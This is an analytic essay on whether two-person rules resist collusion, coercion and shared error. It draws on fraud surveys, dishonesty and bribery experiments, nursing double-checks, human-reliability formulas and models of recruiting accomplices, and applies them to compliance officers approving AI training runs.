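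The true share of collusive frauds is probably lower, because ACFE asked each examiner only for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Suppose every examiner had investigated five frauds, one of them by a pair, and the pair's fraud was the largest in half of the cases reported. Half of the examiners would then report collusion, although only a fifth of the frauds involved it. This effect could be large, since 59% of the respondents had investigated more than five cases in two years. On the other hand, the survey leaves out undiscovered frauds, and collusion may be more common among those because colluding employees can hide each other's actions.

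In frauds involving more than one person, 48% of the accomplices were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. If 48% of those frauds involved a second employee, about 24% of all the frauds involved two or more employees. That figure overstates how often people defeat two-person control, because two employees can collude even if neither was responsible for checking the other.

The survey also doesn't include how many people wanted to commit fraud but gave up because they needed a partner, which is the number that matters most here. A company with excellent two-person controls might suffer very few frauds, nearly all of them collusive. The high share of collusion would then be a sign that the controls worked.

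Larger losses do not prove that partners make a fraud more damaging. ACFE suggests that several people can get around controls more easily, but a large potential gain may also attract more people. Seniority can also increase both the loss and the number of people involved, because executives have access to more money and more subordinates to involve.

Some of the findings are encouraging for two-person control because they show that colleagues sometimes report one another, unlike the officers at Malmstrom. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of the frauds.

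People may have less reason to report an executive than an ordinary employee. Employers dismissed 75% of the ordinary employees who committed fraud, but 52% of the owners and executives who did. They left 12% of these owners and executives unpunished, compared with 2% of the employees. A compliance officer who discovered that a company's leaders were hiding a training run would need to report it to someone outside the company.

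Criminal record checks would have caught few of the perpetrators. Only 4% had a previous fraud conviction, and 88% had never faced a fraud charge. Examiners recalled at least one warning sign in 84% of cases, most often that the person was living beyond their means. But the examiners already knew these people were guilty, and ACFE did not measure how many honest employees showed the same signs.

### When robbers coerce both people

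Both partners can be honest and still give in, as the two guards did at Brink's-Mat. The haul there included £26 million in gold.

Pedersen recounts that the robbers of the Northern Bank in Belfast prepared more elaborately. On the night of December 19, 2004, they took over the homes of Chris Ward, a bank official, and Kevin McMullan, his supervisor. Both men had keys to the vault. The robbers held Ward's family, kidnapped McMullan's wife and told the men to go to work the next day. Ward and McMullan waited until their colleagues had left at six, then let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million over two hours.

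Some security consultants advise keeping the two people apart. In one procedure for credit unions, the first employee enters the building alone in the morning while the second watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The first checks the building, then comes out to signal that it is safe. If the signal does not come in time, the second calls the police. A robber hiding inside could not open the vault by capturing the first employee, because opening it takes both. The procedure would have been little use at the Northern Bank, where the robbers had taken control of both men's homes the night before.

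Keeping one approver's identity secret would make coercion harder, as long as no insider revealed it. This may be impractical at an AI developer, because a compliance officer has to work with the staff and inspect their records.

The robbers needed Ward and McMullan to cooperate for only about a day. Anyone who forced a compliance officer to approve a covert run would have to keep the officer quiet for the weeks or months of the run, and probably afterwards. A criminal gang would find that difficult. A state could keep threatening the officer's family for years, and if the officer lived under its authority, the officer might have nowhere safe to report the threat.

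### Partners from separate organizations

Casinos try to make collusion harder by choosing the two people from different parts of the business. Pedersen draws on a 2013 study in which Matthew Bunn and Kathryn Glynn asked casino security managers about their practices. Two employees from separate organizations within the casino must agree before anyone enters or leaves the vault or moves cash or chips, and both must sign the count. Often a cashier and someone from the state's gaming commission watch the money count.

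Partners who answer to different managers have fewer chances to become friends or learn the same shortcuts, and no single manager can order both of them to break the rule. The commission's representative also protects against the casino itself, which might want to understate its income. At an AI developer, a compliance officer appointed and paid by a regulator would be in a similar position to the commission's representative, while one employed by the developer would be more like a cashier from another department.

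Not all casinos follow these practices, and an armed insider can bypass them. In 2007 a security technician with money problems used a gun to force his way into the vault of a California casino, tied up four employees and left with more than $1 million. He had passed the casino's background checks. Having several people in the vault did not stop him, because he did not need their agreement.

Bunn and Glynn's account is good evidence of how casinos design their controls, but it doesn't show how much pairing people from separate organizations reduces theft, since nobody has compared otherwise similar casinos that choose their pairs differently. Experiments on shared dishonesty allow closer comparisons, though with much smaller stakes.

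## Experiments on pairs, checkers and shared dishonesty

In an experiment, researchers can assign similar people to act alone or in pairs and compare their behavior. Most experiments on shared dishonesty involve students playing simple games for a few euros. The results give little support to the idea that a second person keeps the first one honest. Pairs often lied more than people acting alone, especially when both partners gained from the lie and could talk to each other.

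### Partners who share the gain

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had 20 pairs of people in Germany play a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second player saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a result. If the two reports matched, each player received that number of euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

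The pairs reported a match in more than four rounds out of five, whereas honest pairs would match in about one in six. Half of the second players reported a match in every round. Another 36 people played both roles alone, and they also lied, but less often.

Weisel and Shalvi also changed what the second player could earn, with 20 new pairs for each version:

| Version | Matches in 20 rounds | Share |
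|---|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 | 17% |
| Second player gets €1 whatever happens | 8.3 | 42% |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 | 55% |
| Second player gets €1 for any match | 12.2 | 61% |
| Second player gets €6 for any match | 15.3 | 77% |
| Both players get the number they matched on | 16.3 | 82% |

Fixing the second player's pay cut the number of matching reports by about half. Some second players still lied, although only their partner could profit. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player alone decided whether the reports matched. The difference between shared and fixed pay also appeared in a second experiment with 236 people in the United Kingdom, where doubling the payments changed little.

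A compliance officer with a fixed salary would be like the second player who received €1 whatever happened, while one who owned shares in the developer would have a stake in the result. But the dice game did not test checking, because the second player could not see the first player's die and had no duty to report anything.

Later experiments found less lying. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which Weisel and Shalvi co-wrote, combined 123 experimental conditions in which 10,923 people made 87,771 decisions. In the 32 conditions that used the dice game with shared pay, second players reported a match in 52% of rounds on average. This was below the 82% in the original experiment but still three times the rate expected from honest reporting.

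To compare 21 tasks, Leib and colleagues gave each group a score. A score of 0% means the group earned what honest people would expect to earn, and 100% means it earned as much as lying could bring. A pair in the dice game that reported two fours would earn €4 each and score 63%, because honest players average €0.58 each per round, the maximum is €6, and (4 − 0.58) ÷ (6 − 0.58) is 0.63. The average score was 36%, so groups generally took much less than they could have.

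The meta-analysis found no significant difference between groups whose members all earned the same and groups whose members could earn different amounts. The dice experiment's seemingly contrary result comes from a slightly different comparison. Lying fell most when the second player had nothing to gain, whereas unequal pay can still give everyone a reason to lie. Second players who got €6 for any match lied about as much as those with an equal share. The meta-analysis estimate is also imprecise. Groups with unequal pay scored about 10 points lower, with a margin of error from roughly 22 points lower to 2 points higher.

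Groups scored about 17 points lower when their lies cost other participants or a charity money, rather than only the experimenter. Partners also tended to behave alike. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players matched in every round, compared with 26% otherwise. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, Gross and De Dreu first identified which participants tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule breakers 41%. Screening for ordinary rule-following may therefore reduce shared dishonesty, at least when a small test is soon followed by a small temptation.

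The scores behind these averages ranged from about zero to 96%, and almost none of that spread was due to chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticized an earlier meta-analysis of individual dishonesty, arguing that even experiments in which people privately flip a coin are too different to combine. That objection applies at least as strongly to 21 different group tasks. Journals have retracted several papers on dishonesty since 2021, after allegations that researchers had fabricated data. Comparisons within a single experiment are therefore more informative than the overall average.

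### Bribing two officials instead of one

The closest laboratory version of two-person control is a bribery game with two officials. Companies and anti-corruption bodies call such control the four-eyes principle, because two people must take part in a decision.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle on 192 people in Munich. One player could offer money to an official, who could accept it and then decide whether to do a favor in return. The favor gained the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

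In some groups two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed a second time, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still could not agree, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the officials had decided independently, adding a second one could only have lowered the success rate. Schikora analyzed the officials' messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people harmed. Pairs also seemed better at working out that returning a favor for a large bribe would bring more bribes later.

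The experiment included only 28 pairs of officials, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the result is a clear warning that giving a second person the power to refuse does little to prevent dishonesty if that person would rather have the money.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a more encouraging result in an experiment published in 2019. They required two bribers to agree before paying a bribe, and did not let them communicate. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

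The two experiments differed in who needed a partner as well as in whether partners could talk. In a seminar paper written at the University of Passau, Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tried to isolate the effect of talking. All bribes needed the consent of two officials, but only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. The results for 178 bribes were:

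| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both officials refused | 25% | 38% |
| The officials disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to choose the same thing. Under a rule that requires two approvals, a disagreement blocks the deal. Anything that makes the two people more likely to agree can therefore weaken the rule, even if it makes neither of them less honest.

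This evidence is weak on its own. The 177 participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was Horten tearing up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. The statistical test also seems to treat every bribe as independent, although the same people made several decisions.

In two experiments described in Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption*, Tønnesen and colleagues found that partners who could talk were more dishonest together, even if they only made casual conversation unrelated to the task. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual may be a stronger way to reduce dishonest behaviour* reports that a 2026 study by Zickfeld and colleagues found groups no more dishonest than individuals, most likely because members could not communicate.

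Zickfeld and colleagues also found that a risk of punishment reduced cheating, and that punishing the whole group worked better than punishing only the individual. An employer should be careful about copying this, because if both partners will be punished for what one of them did, the honest partner has a reason to keep quiet about it afterwards.

Two missile officers on a shift cannot avoid talking, and a compliance officer also needs to discuss a training run with the engineers who prepare it. The experiments are a reason for the compliance officer to record a provisional decision before discussing the run with people who want it approved.

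### Finding a partner who will not cheat

In the games described so far, the experimenter assigned the partners. An insider at a company or a missile base would have to find a partner and then trust that person not to take advantage.

*Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a dice game played by 378 students in Rome. In each of 30 rounds, players could stay out and receive 2 units, or look for a partner within their group of six. Partners who reported the same number each earned that number. But the second player could instead report exactly one less than the first and take the sum of both numbers, leaving the partner with nothing. An honest player could expect to earn only about 1 unit by entering, so entering made sense only for players who planned to lie and trusted their partner to lie too without undercutting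 them.

The students' success depended heavily on what they knew about one another:

| What players could see | Pairs that matched on six | Second players who cheated a partner who had reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner's last report, without identity | 9% | 40% |
| Current partner's last report and identity | 12% | 44% |
| Last reports and identities of everyone in the group who had played | 39% | 25% |

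With little information, the pairs rarely managed to tell the most profitable lie. Public information made it easier to find willing partners, and probably gave players a reason to protect their reputation as reliable cheats. By chance, the students in the group with public information had taken part in more previous experiments and had lied more when playing alone. Andrighetto and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a large difference between the groups.

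Colleagues who have worked together for years know who bends rules and who keeps secrets. This may be one reason the answers at Malmstrom spread so widely. Rotating partners would give people less time to learn this about each other.

The game leaves out the risk of being reported, because a student who did not want to cheat could only stay out. It therefore probably understates how hard it is to recruit an accomplice where honest people can safely report the attempt.

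### Students, professionals and small stakes

Students might behave differently from people whose work involves this kind of control. *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) compared 222 students with 186 finance professionals, who often work under a four-eyes rule. Each participant decided what share of 16 other people's money to take, once alone and once with a partner. Partners could chat and had to agree on one figure.

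Individuals took 67% on average and pairs took 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deciding in pairs made no clear difference among students or among professionals. Students took slightly more than professionals, 69% against 65%, but this gap mostly disappeared once Bachler and colleagues accounted for age, sex and other differences. They ran the analysis in 960 reasonable ways, and none showed a significant effect of deciding in pairs.

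This is some reassurance that the results don't apply only to students. But the professionals were not tested on their actual work, and they broke no rule by taking the money, unlike an officer who helps with an unauthorized launch. The instructions for the Munich bribery game did not mention bribery. Leib and colleagues deliberately left out experiments that punished lying, so their results cannot show how well the threat of punishment deters it.

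These differences could make officers and engineers either more or less honest than the students who played dice games. People lied less in experiments outside the laboratory and when their lies harmed others, which suggests that officers and engineers would be more honest. But in games where partners decided one after another, groups lied somewhat more when they could earn more, and an engineer whose shares would rise in value if a training run succeeded might have far more to gain than any experiment has offered. The percentages from these games therefore can't be used to estimate how many engineers or officers would collude. The comparisons between conditions, such as fixed and shared pay, are more likely to apply to them, but nobody has tested these comparisons on people guarding a weapon or approving a training run.

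### A second look at medicines

Hospitals use a second person mainly to catch honest mistakes. Before giving some medicines, a nurse must ask a colleague to check the drug, the dose and the patient. The check is independent if the colleague works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the first nurse shares it beforehand, for example by saying "this is five milligrams, isn't it?"

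In a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Australia. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for only 1%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%.

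The nurses nearly always brought in a second person, but it was unclear whether this reduced errors. Where a double check was compulsory, the odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that got one than for doses that did not, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study could not rule out a modest benefit, partly because so few doses went without a proper check. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

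Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do it, but the checks were not randomly assigned. Careful nurses may have asked for more of them, or nurses may have paid more attention to a colleague's request than to a routine duty. Double checks took more than six minutes on average, so the compulsory ones used a lot of nursing time for an uncertain benefit.

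Controlled evidence is scarcer but more favorable. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues reported a randomized experiment in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient and could catch two planted errors. A third of the nurses assigned to double-check found a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. All of the double-checkers noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The sample was small, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

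Like a primed nurse, the crews at Minot in 2007 already had an answer in mind, because the day's plan listed the missiles as harmless. A compliance officer could avoid this problem by estimating the size of a training run from the number of chips and hours reserved before seeing the developer's own figure. If the two figures differed, the officer would have a specific reason to ask questions. An officer who saw the developer's figure first would be more likely to look for reasons to accept it.

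### When somebody else refuses

A second person who spots a problem must also be willing to refuse. The best-known evidence on whether people refuse comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In a standard version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

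In another version, each participant worked with two more actors, who posed as fellow volunteers. When one actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When both actors obeyed throughout, 29 of 40 did. Seeing others refuse made a much larger difference than seeing others obey.

A third version gives less reason to rely on a second person. An actor pressed the shock switch while the participant did only a supporting task, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. They could have walked out, but most people seem to find it easier to go along when someone else performs the act. An officer who only signs a form while engineers start the run might feel similarly detached from the result.

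Critics have since raised serious doubts about Milgram's experiments, which deceived participants and distressed many of them. The psychologist Gina Perry found from recordings and papers in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue. Many participants said afterwards that they had suspected the shocks were fake. In a 2020 reanalysis, Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the victim was in pain were more likely to stop. The 65% obedience rate in the standard version may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. It is harder to explain why fewer people obeyed after the actors refused, unless the experimenter pressed them less in that version.

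Jerry Burger's partial replication of Milgram's experiment, published in 2009, casts more direct doubt on the power of a single dissenter. For ethical reasons, Burger stopped each session once it was clear whether the participant would go beyond 150 volts. Without a dissenter, 70% of 40 participants were ready to continue. After watching one person refuse at 90 volts, 63% of 30 were still ready, a difference that could easily be chance. One early refusal may not be enough to make others stop. Milgram's participants had seen two people refuse, and the refusals came later, when the victim was already demanding to be let out.

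Participants in both experiments also risked little by refusing. They could keep their money, go home and never see the experimenter again. A compliance officer who refused to approve a training run could lose their job, and so could a junior engineer who followed the officer's example. Some engineers might still refuse to start the run if they heard about the officer's refusal and had legal protection, but they might never hear about it if it stayed private.

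## The mathematics of a second person

A tired compliance officer may overlook a mislabeled training run, while a corrupt one recognizes it and signs anyway. The chance that a second person also fails to stop the run has to be calculated differently in each case. With honest mistakes, it depends on how often two people make the same one, but with corruption the calculation must account for a wrongdoer's ability to look for the partner most likely to agree.

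### When both people miss the same fault

Suppose each of two people misses a fault with probability N. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability N². When N is 1%, both miss one fault in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single person.

Partners are rarely that independent, because they have often had the same training, use the same documents and trust each other. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave engineers a way to allow for this. They wrote the handbook at Sandia for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has:

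| Dependence | Chance the second fails once the first has | Value when N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even with low dependence, a joint failure is about six times as likely as it would be with independence, and with high dependence it is about 50 times as likely.

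*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the formulas into one, a + (1 − a)N. The weight a is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. It can be read as the chance that the second person repeats the first one's mistake. Otherwise, the second person fails with probability N, the same as someone working alone.

Dependence also reduces the benefit of better training. When training cuts N from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that both partners fail falls by a factor of 100 if they are independent, but only by a factor of about 10 if they are highly dependent.

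Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction, the check is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, although the person may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. A tax firm that receives a false but believable list of expenses is completely dependent on the client, since it cannot detect either a mistake or a lie.

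The handbook's weights are little more than informed guesses. Swain and Guttmann rejected one set because it made joint errors implausibly rare, and another because it left too large a gap between zero and low dependence. They called the weights they chose interim, and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Yang and Park report that analysts have nevertheless used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

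Yang and Park tried to estimate the weight from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor. In eight pairs of actions, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, so some actions were far more dependent than the handbook's middle levels. But the two actions in each pair failed together only once or twice, and the same student performed both. The NRC had already published a different method in 2021, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. Nobody seems to have measured the weight for two people who guard a weapon or approve a training run.

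### How much a checker catches

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker misses another person's error. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they relied on studies of factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production:

| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| The checker takes a separate measurement | 1% |
| Special, one-time check | 5% |
| Routine check with a checklist | 10% |
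| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One partner reads out the steps and watches the other perform them | 50% |

Much two-person work on nuclear weapons resembles the last kind. If the handbook is roughly right, a partner who reads and watches halves the number of errors, which is useful, but independence would reduce them a hundredfold. A compliance officer who measured chip use directly would be closer to the first row.

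Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns. In one experiment with electronics inspectors, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found another 15% or so. Together the three found about 75%, whereas three independent inspections, each catching 45% of the remaining defects, would have found 83%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. These inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected routine checkers to do worse. They advised analysts to give no credit for a third checker.

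All these figures assume that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt, then watch the assembler apply it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler, a friend, what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector, and neither of them appears to have read the meter. An analyst who assumed that the inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

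### Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

The first is common-cause failure. An added part can create a new way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor recounts two of Sagan's examples. Adding two engines to an aircraft protects it against losing all its engines, but doubles the number that could explode and bring it down. Adding bodyguards raises the chance that one of them is an infiltrator.

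The second reason is shirking. Guards, unlike engines, know about each other and may relax if they expect a colleague to act. The third is overconfidence, which Sagan calls overcompensation. People who feel safer may take greater risks.

The size of the shirking effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, describes an example in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn found it more plausible that each addition would reduce everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion, such as 15% or 5%. If one successful guard is enough and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force as a whole does this well:

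| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a force of six guards is useless, but adding a second guard helps in every column. Two guards would be worse than one only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to below 50%.

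More generally, if one person working alone misses a share q of faults, two otherwise independent people do worse only if each misses more than the square root of q. If one person alone misses 1%, each of the two would have to miss more than 10%. Swain and Guttmann gave a similar answer to people who feared that workers would become careless if they knew a checker would follow. If the checker misses one error in ten, the worker would have to make more than ten times as many errors before the check did any harm. If the checker misses half, the worker would only have to make more than twice as many, so shirking is most dangerous when the check is already weak.

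Bunn also gave reasons why extra guards might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It would also have enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks. Bunn noted that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. But a plant that expanded in a hurry might overwork its guards or check new recruits less thoroughly.

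No public data could settle how strong these effects were. Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Westrum (2004) argued in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants* that a plant's culture matters more than the size of its guard force, and that more guards would do little where the culture is poor.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Common-cause failure could produce this effect, and shirking wasted effort and made the problem worse. Overconfidence did not produce it. A simulation can test whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot establish how real guards behave.

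The infiltrator problem is less serious for a two-person rule than for a guard force. Each extra guard is one more person who could let attackers in, whereas a second approver cannot start a training run alone. That advantage would disappear if the developer gave the approver a login that could start runs.

### Finding a willing partner

The calculation for malice uses a different number, the fraction c of compliance officers who would agree to help with a covert run. If the developer assigns an officer at random and the wrongdoer has to accept that officer, the chance of getting a willing one is c.

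A wrongdoer who can choose does better. If there are m officers and the wrongdoer can tell which of them are willing, the plan fails only if all m are unwilling. The chance of that is (1 − c)^m when each officer's willingness is independent of the others', so the chance of finding at least one partner is 1 − (1 − c)^m:

| Fraction willing (c) | 1 officer | 5 officers | 10 officers | 50 officers |
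|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

A larger pool of officers increases the risk only if the wrongdoer can choose a partner from it. If 5% of officers are willing to collude, a wrongdoer who can choose among ten has a 40% chance of finding an accomplice, compared with 5% if the partner is assigned at random. In this example, random assignment reduces the risk about as much as cutting the fraction of willing officers by a factor of ten while still letting the wrongdoer choose.

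Requiring a second officer's approval, as in Russia's three-person rule, also helps. The wrongdoer would then need two willing officers out of ten, and the chance of finding them is about 9%. But this assumes that each officer's willingness is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that everyone is willing in 5% of offices and nobody is in the rest. The wrongdoer's chance is then 5% whether the rule requires one accomplice or five. This is common-cause failure again, with a shared culture as the cause. The exam cheating at Malmstrom suggests that dishonesty does cluster, at least when the offense seems minor.

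### The risk of asking

A wrongdoer usually cannot tell who is willing without asking, and the person asked may report it. Let c be the chance that an officer is willing, and r the chance that an unwilling officer reports the approach. Suppose the wrongdoer asks up to ten officers, one at a time, stopping when someone agrees or reports the plan. If c is 5%, the chance of finding a partner before being reported is 40% when r is zero, 27% when r is 10%, and about 10% when r is 50%.

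It also matters what the wrongdoer stands to gain and lose. Call the gain from a successful approach G and the penalty after a report L. One approach succeeds with probability c. It leads to a report with probability (1 − c)r, because the officer must be both unwilling and ready to report. Asking therefore pays only if

cG > (1 − c)rL.

Suppose c is 5%, r is 50%, the gain is worth $1 million and the penalty is ten times that. Approaching a second person then has an expected gain of $50,000 and an expected loss of $4.75 million, so a wrongdoer who weighed the two would not ask.

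With these stakes, asking is a bad bet for the wrongdoer unless r is below about 0.5%. The wrongdoer could instead look for an officer much more likely than average to agree, but with r at 50%, the chance that this officer is willing would have to exceed rL ÷ (G + rL), or 83%.

Few strangers would inspire that much confidence, but an old friend might. Suppose the wrongdoer drops an ambiguous hint, such as a joke about the rules, and 80% of willing officers respond warmly but only 5% of unwilling ones do. One warm response raises the chance that the officer is willing from 5% to 46%. A second, independent one raises it to 93%, which is enough to make asking worthwhile. Such hints are hard to report because they are easy to deny. John Walker had years of this kind of evidence about the friend and two relatives he recruited.

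A wrongdoer who is protected from punishment has no deterrent. L is then zero and the condition becomes cG > 0, so asking is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other person will agree. This could be true of a chief executive who receives all reports of misconduct, or of a government that orders a covert run on its own territory. If 5% of officers are willing, an executive who could also replace each one who refused would need about 20 appointments on average to find a willing one. An outside authority could restore the deterrent by receiving reports directly and punishing the executive.

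The inequality also assumes that L matters to the wrongdoer. The threat of punishment would not have deterred Andreas Lubitz, who expected to die with his passengers, but he would still have needed a partner if someone else had stayed in the cockpit.

Nobody has measured c or r for nuclear crews or for people who approve training runs. The Pentagon's removal rate of about 4% a year and the 42% of Malmstrom officers implicated in the cheating measure neither. The ratio of L to G is also unknown, and it probably differs enormously between a junior engineer and a chief executive.

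An employer could learn something about c and r by having testers make fake offers to staff. But even if every officer refused, the employer would have to test 59 of them to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% were willing. Few AI developers would employ that many compliance officers. Staff might also suspect a test, and a tester could hardly imitate an offer from the chief executive.

### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

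So far c has been a fixed number, but it surely depends on what the wrongdoer can offer. The economist Jean Tirole published a model of such offers in 1986. An earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes an organization with three levels. A principal, such as an owner, is at the top. An agent, such as a worker, is at the bottom, and the principal cannot see the agent's effort. A supervisor between them sees evidence of that effort and reports on it.

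If the supervisor and the agent cannot exchange secret favors, the principal's problem is easy to solve. A supervisor paid a fixed wage gains nothing by lying and so can report honestly, and the principal can reward or penalize the agent based on the report.

Secret favors can ruin this arrangement. In Tirole's main example, an engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty. The principal can see only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer and the worker can avoid any penalty for faulty pieces by underreporting them and sharing the savings. The report then contains no useful information, and the principal would do better without the engineer.

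This result is extreme because the principal has no other evidence. If the principal could observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, it could tie the engineer's pay to that and get some value from the inspections. For a training run, electricity use might serve as such evidence, if the developer did not control the meter.

Tirole's model also suggests a limit to the dice-game finding that fixed pay reduced lying. An officer on a fixed salary neither gains nor loses money by approving a covert run, so even a small favor could be enough to secure approval unless the officer has a conscience or fears punishment. A regulator relying on money alone would have to pay more for a report than the wrongdoer would pay for silence, and a company's leadership could probably afford a great deal. A large reward might also tempt an officer to make false accusations.

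The favors are rarely cash, which would be easy to recognize as a bribe. Tirole's examples include defense contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with, and workers who spare a lenient foreman trouble on the shop floor. A contractor can always claim that it hired the official for their talent. Tirole draws on published case studies and what the paper calls casual observation, which show that such favors occur but not how common they are.

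Secret deals are hard to enforce in court, so they usually depend on a long relationship in which each side expects future favors. Tirole therefore expects organizations to move supervisors around and to use outsiders, such as consultants. French senior civil servants moved between organizations and had secure jobs and pay, which made them fairly independent of each organization. Organizations may also give supervisors little discretion. A rule that no officer may approve a run without an independent measurement of its size would make a favor harder to grant, because the officer would have to break the rule visibly.

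Who counts as the principal and who as the agent depends on who plans the covert run. If a lone employee plans it, the company is the principal and the employee is the agent. If the company's leadership plans it, the regulator is the principal and the leadership is the agent. In that case, an officer whom the company hires, pays and can promote would receive favors from the agent as a normal part of the job. If a state is behind the run, its own regulator is no longer a useful principal, and only other states could fill that role.

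A corrupt supervisor may also stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. An officer who never opened the logs would leave no false report to find, so it would help if the logs also went automatically to someone else.

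### Leniency for the first to confess

Once two people are in a plot, each depends on the other's silence. Competition authorities exploit this against companies that secretly fix prices. They offer immunity from fines or prosecution to the first company that confesses.

Suppose each partner gains G if both stay silent and loses L if the other confesses. A partner who thinks the other will confess with probability p can expect (1 − p)G − pL from staying silent. Without leniency, confessing brings the full penalty L, so silence is better unless the other is certain to confess. With full leniency, the first to confess gets zero, so confessing is better whenever p is greater than G ÷ (G + L).

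If the penalty is ten times the gain, a 9% suspicion is enough. A reward for confessing lowers the threshold further, to about 5% if the reward is half of G. If the reward equals G, any suspicion is enough. The plot may also never form, because each partner knows in advance that the other will have a reason to confess.

Nobody has measured the suspicion p either, and it would probably be lower between old friends than between partners assigned at random. Adding people to a plot would normally raise p, since any one of them could confess first.

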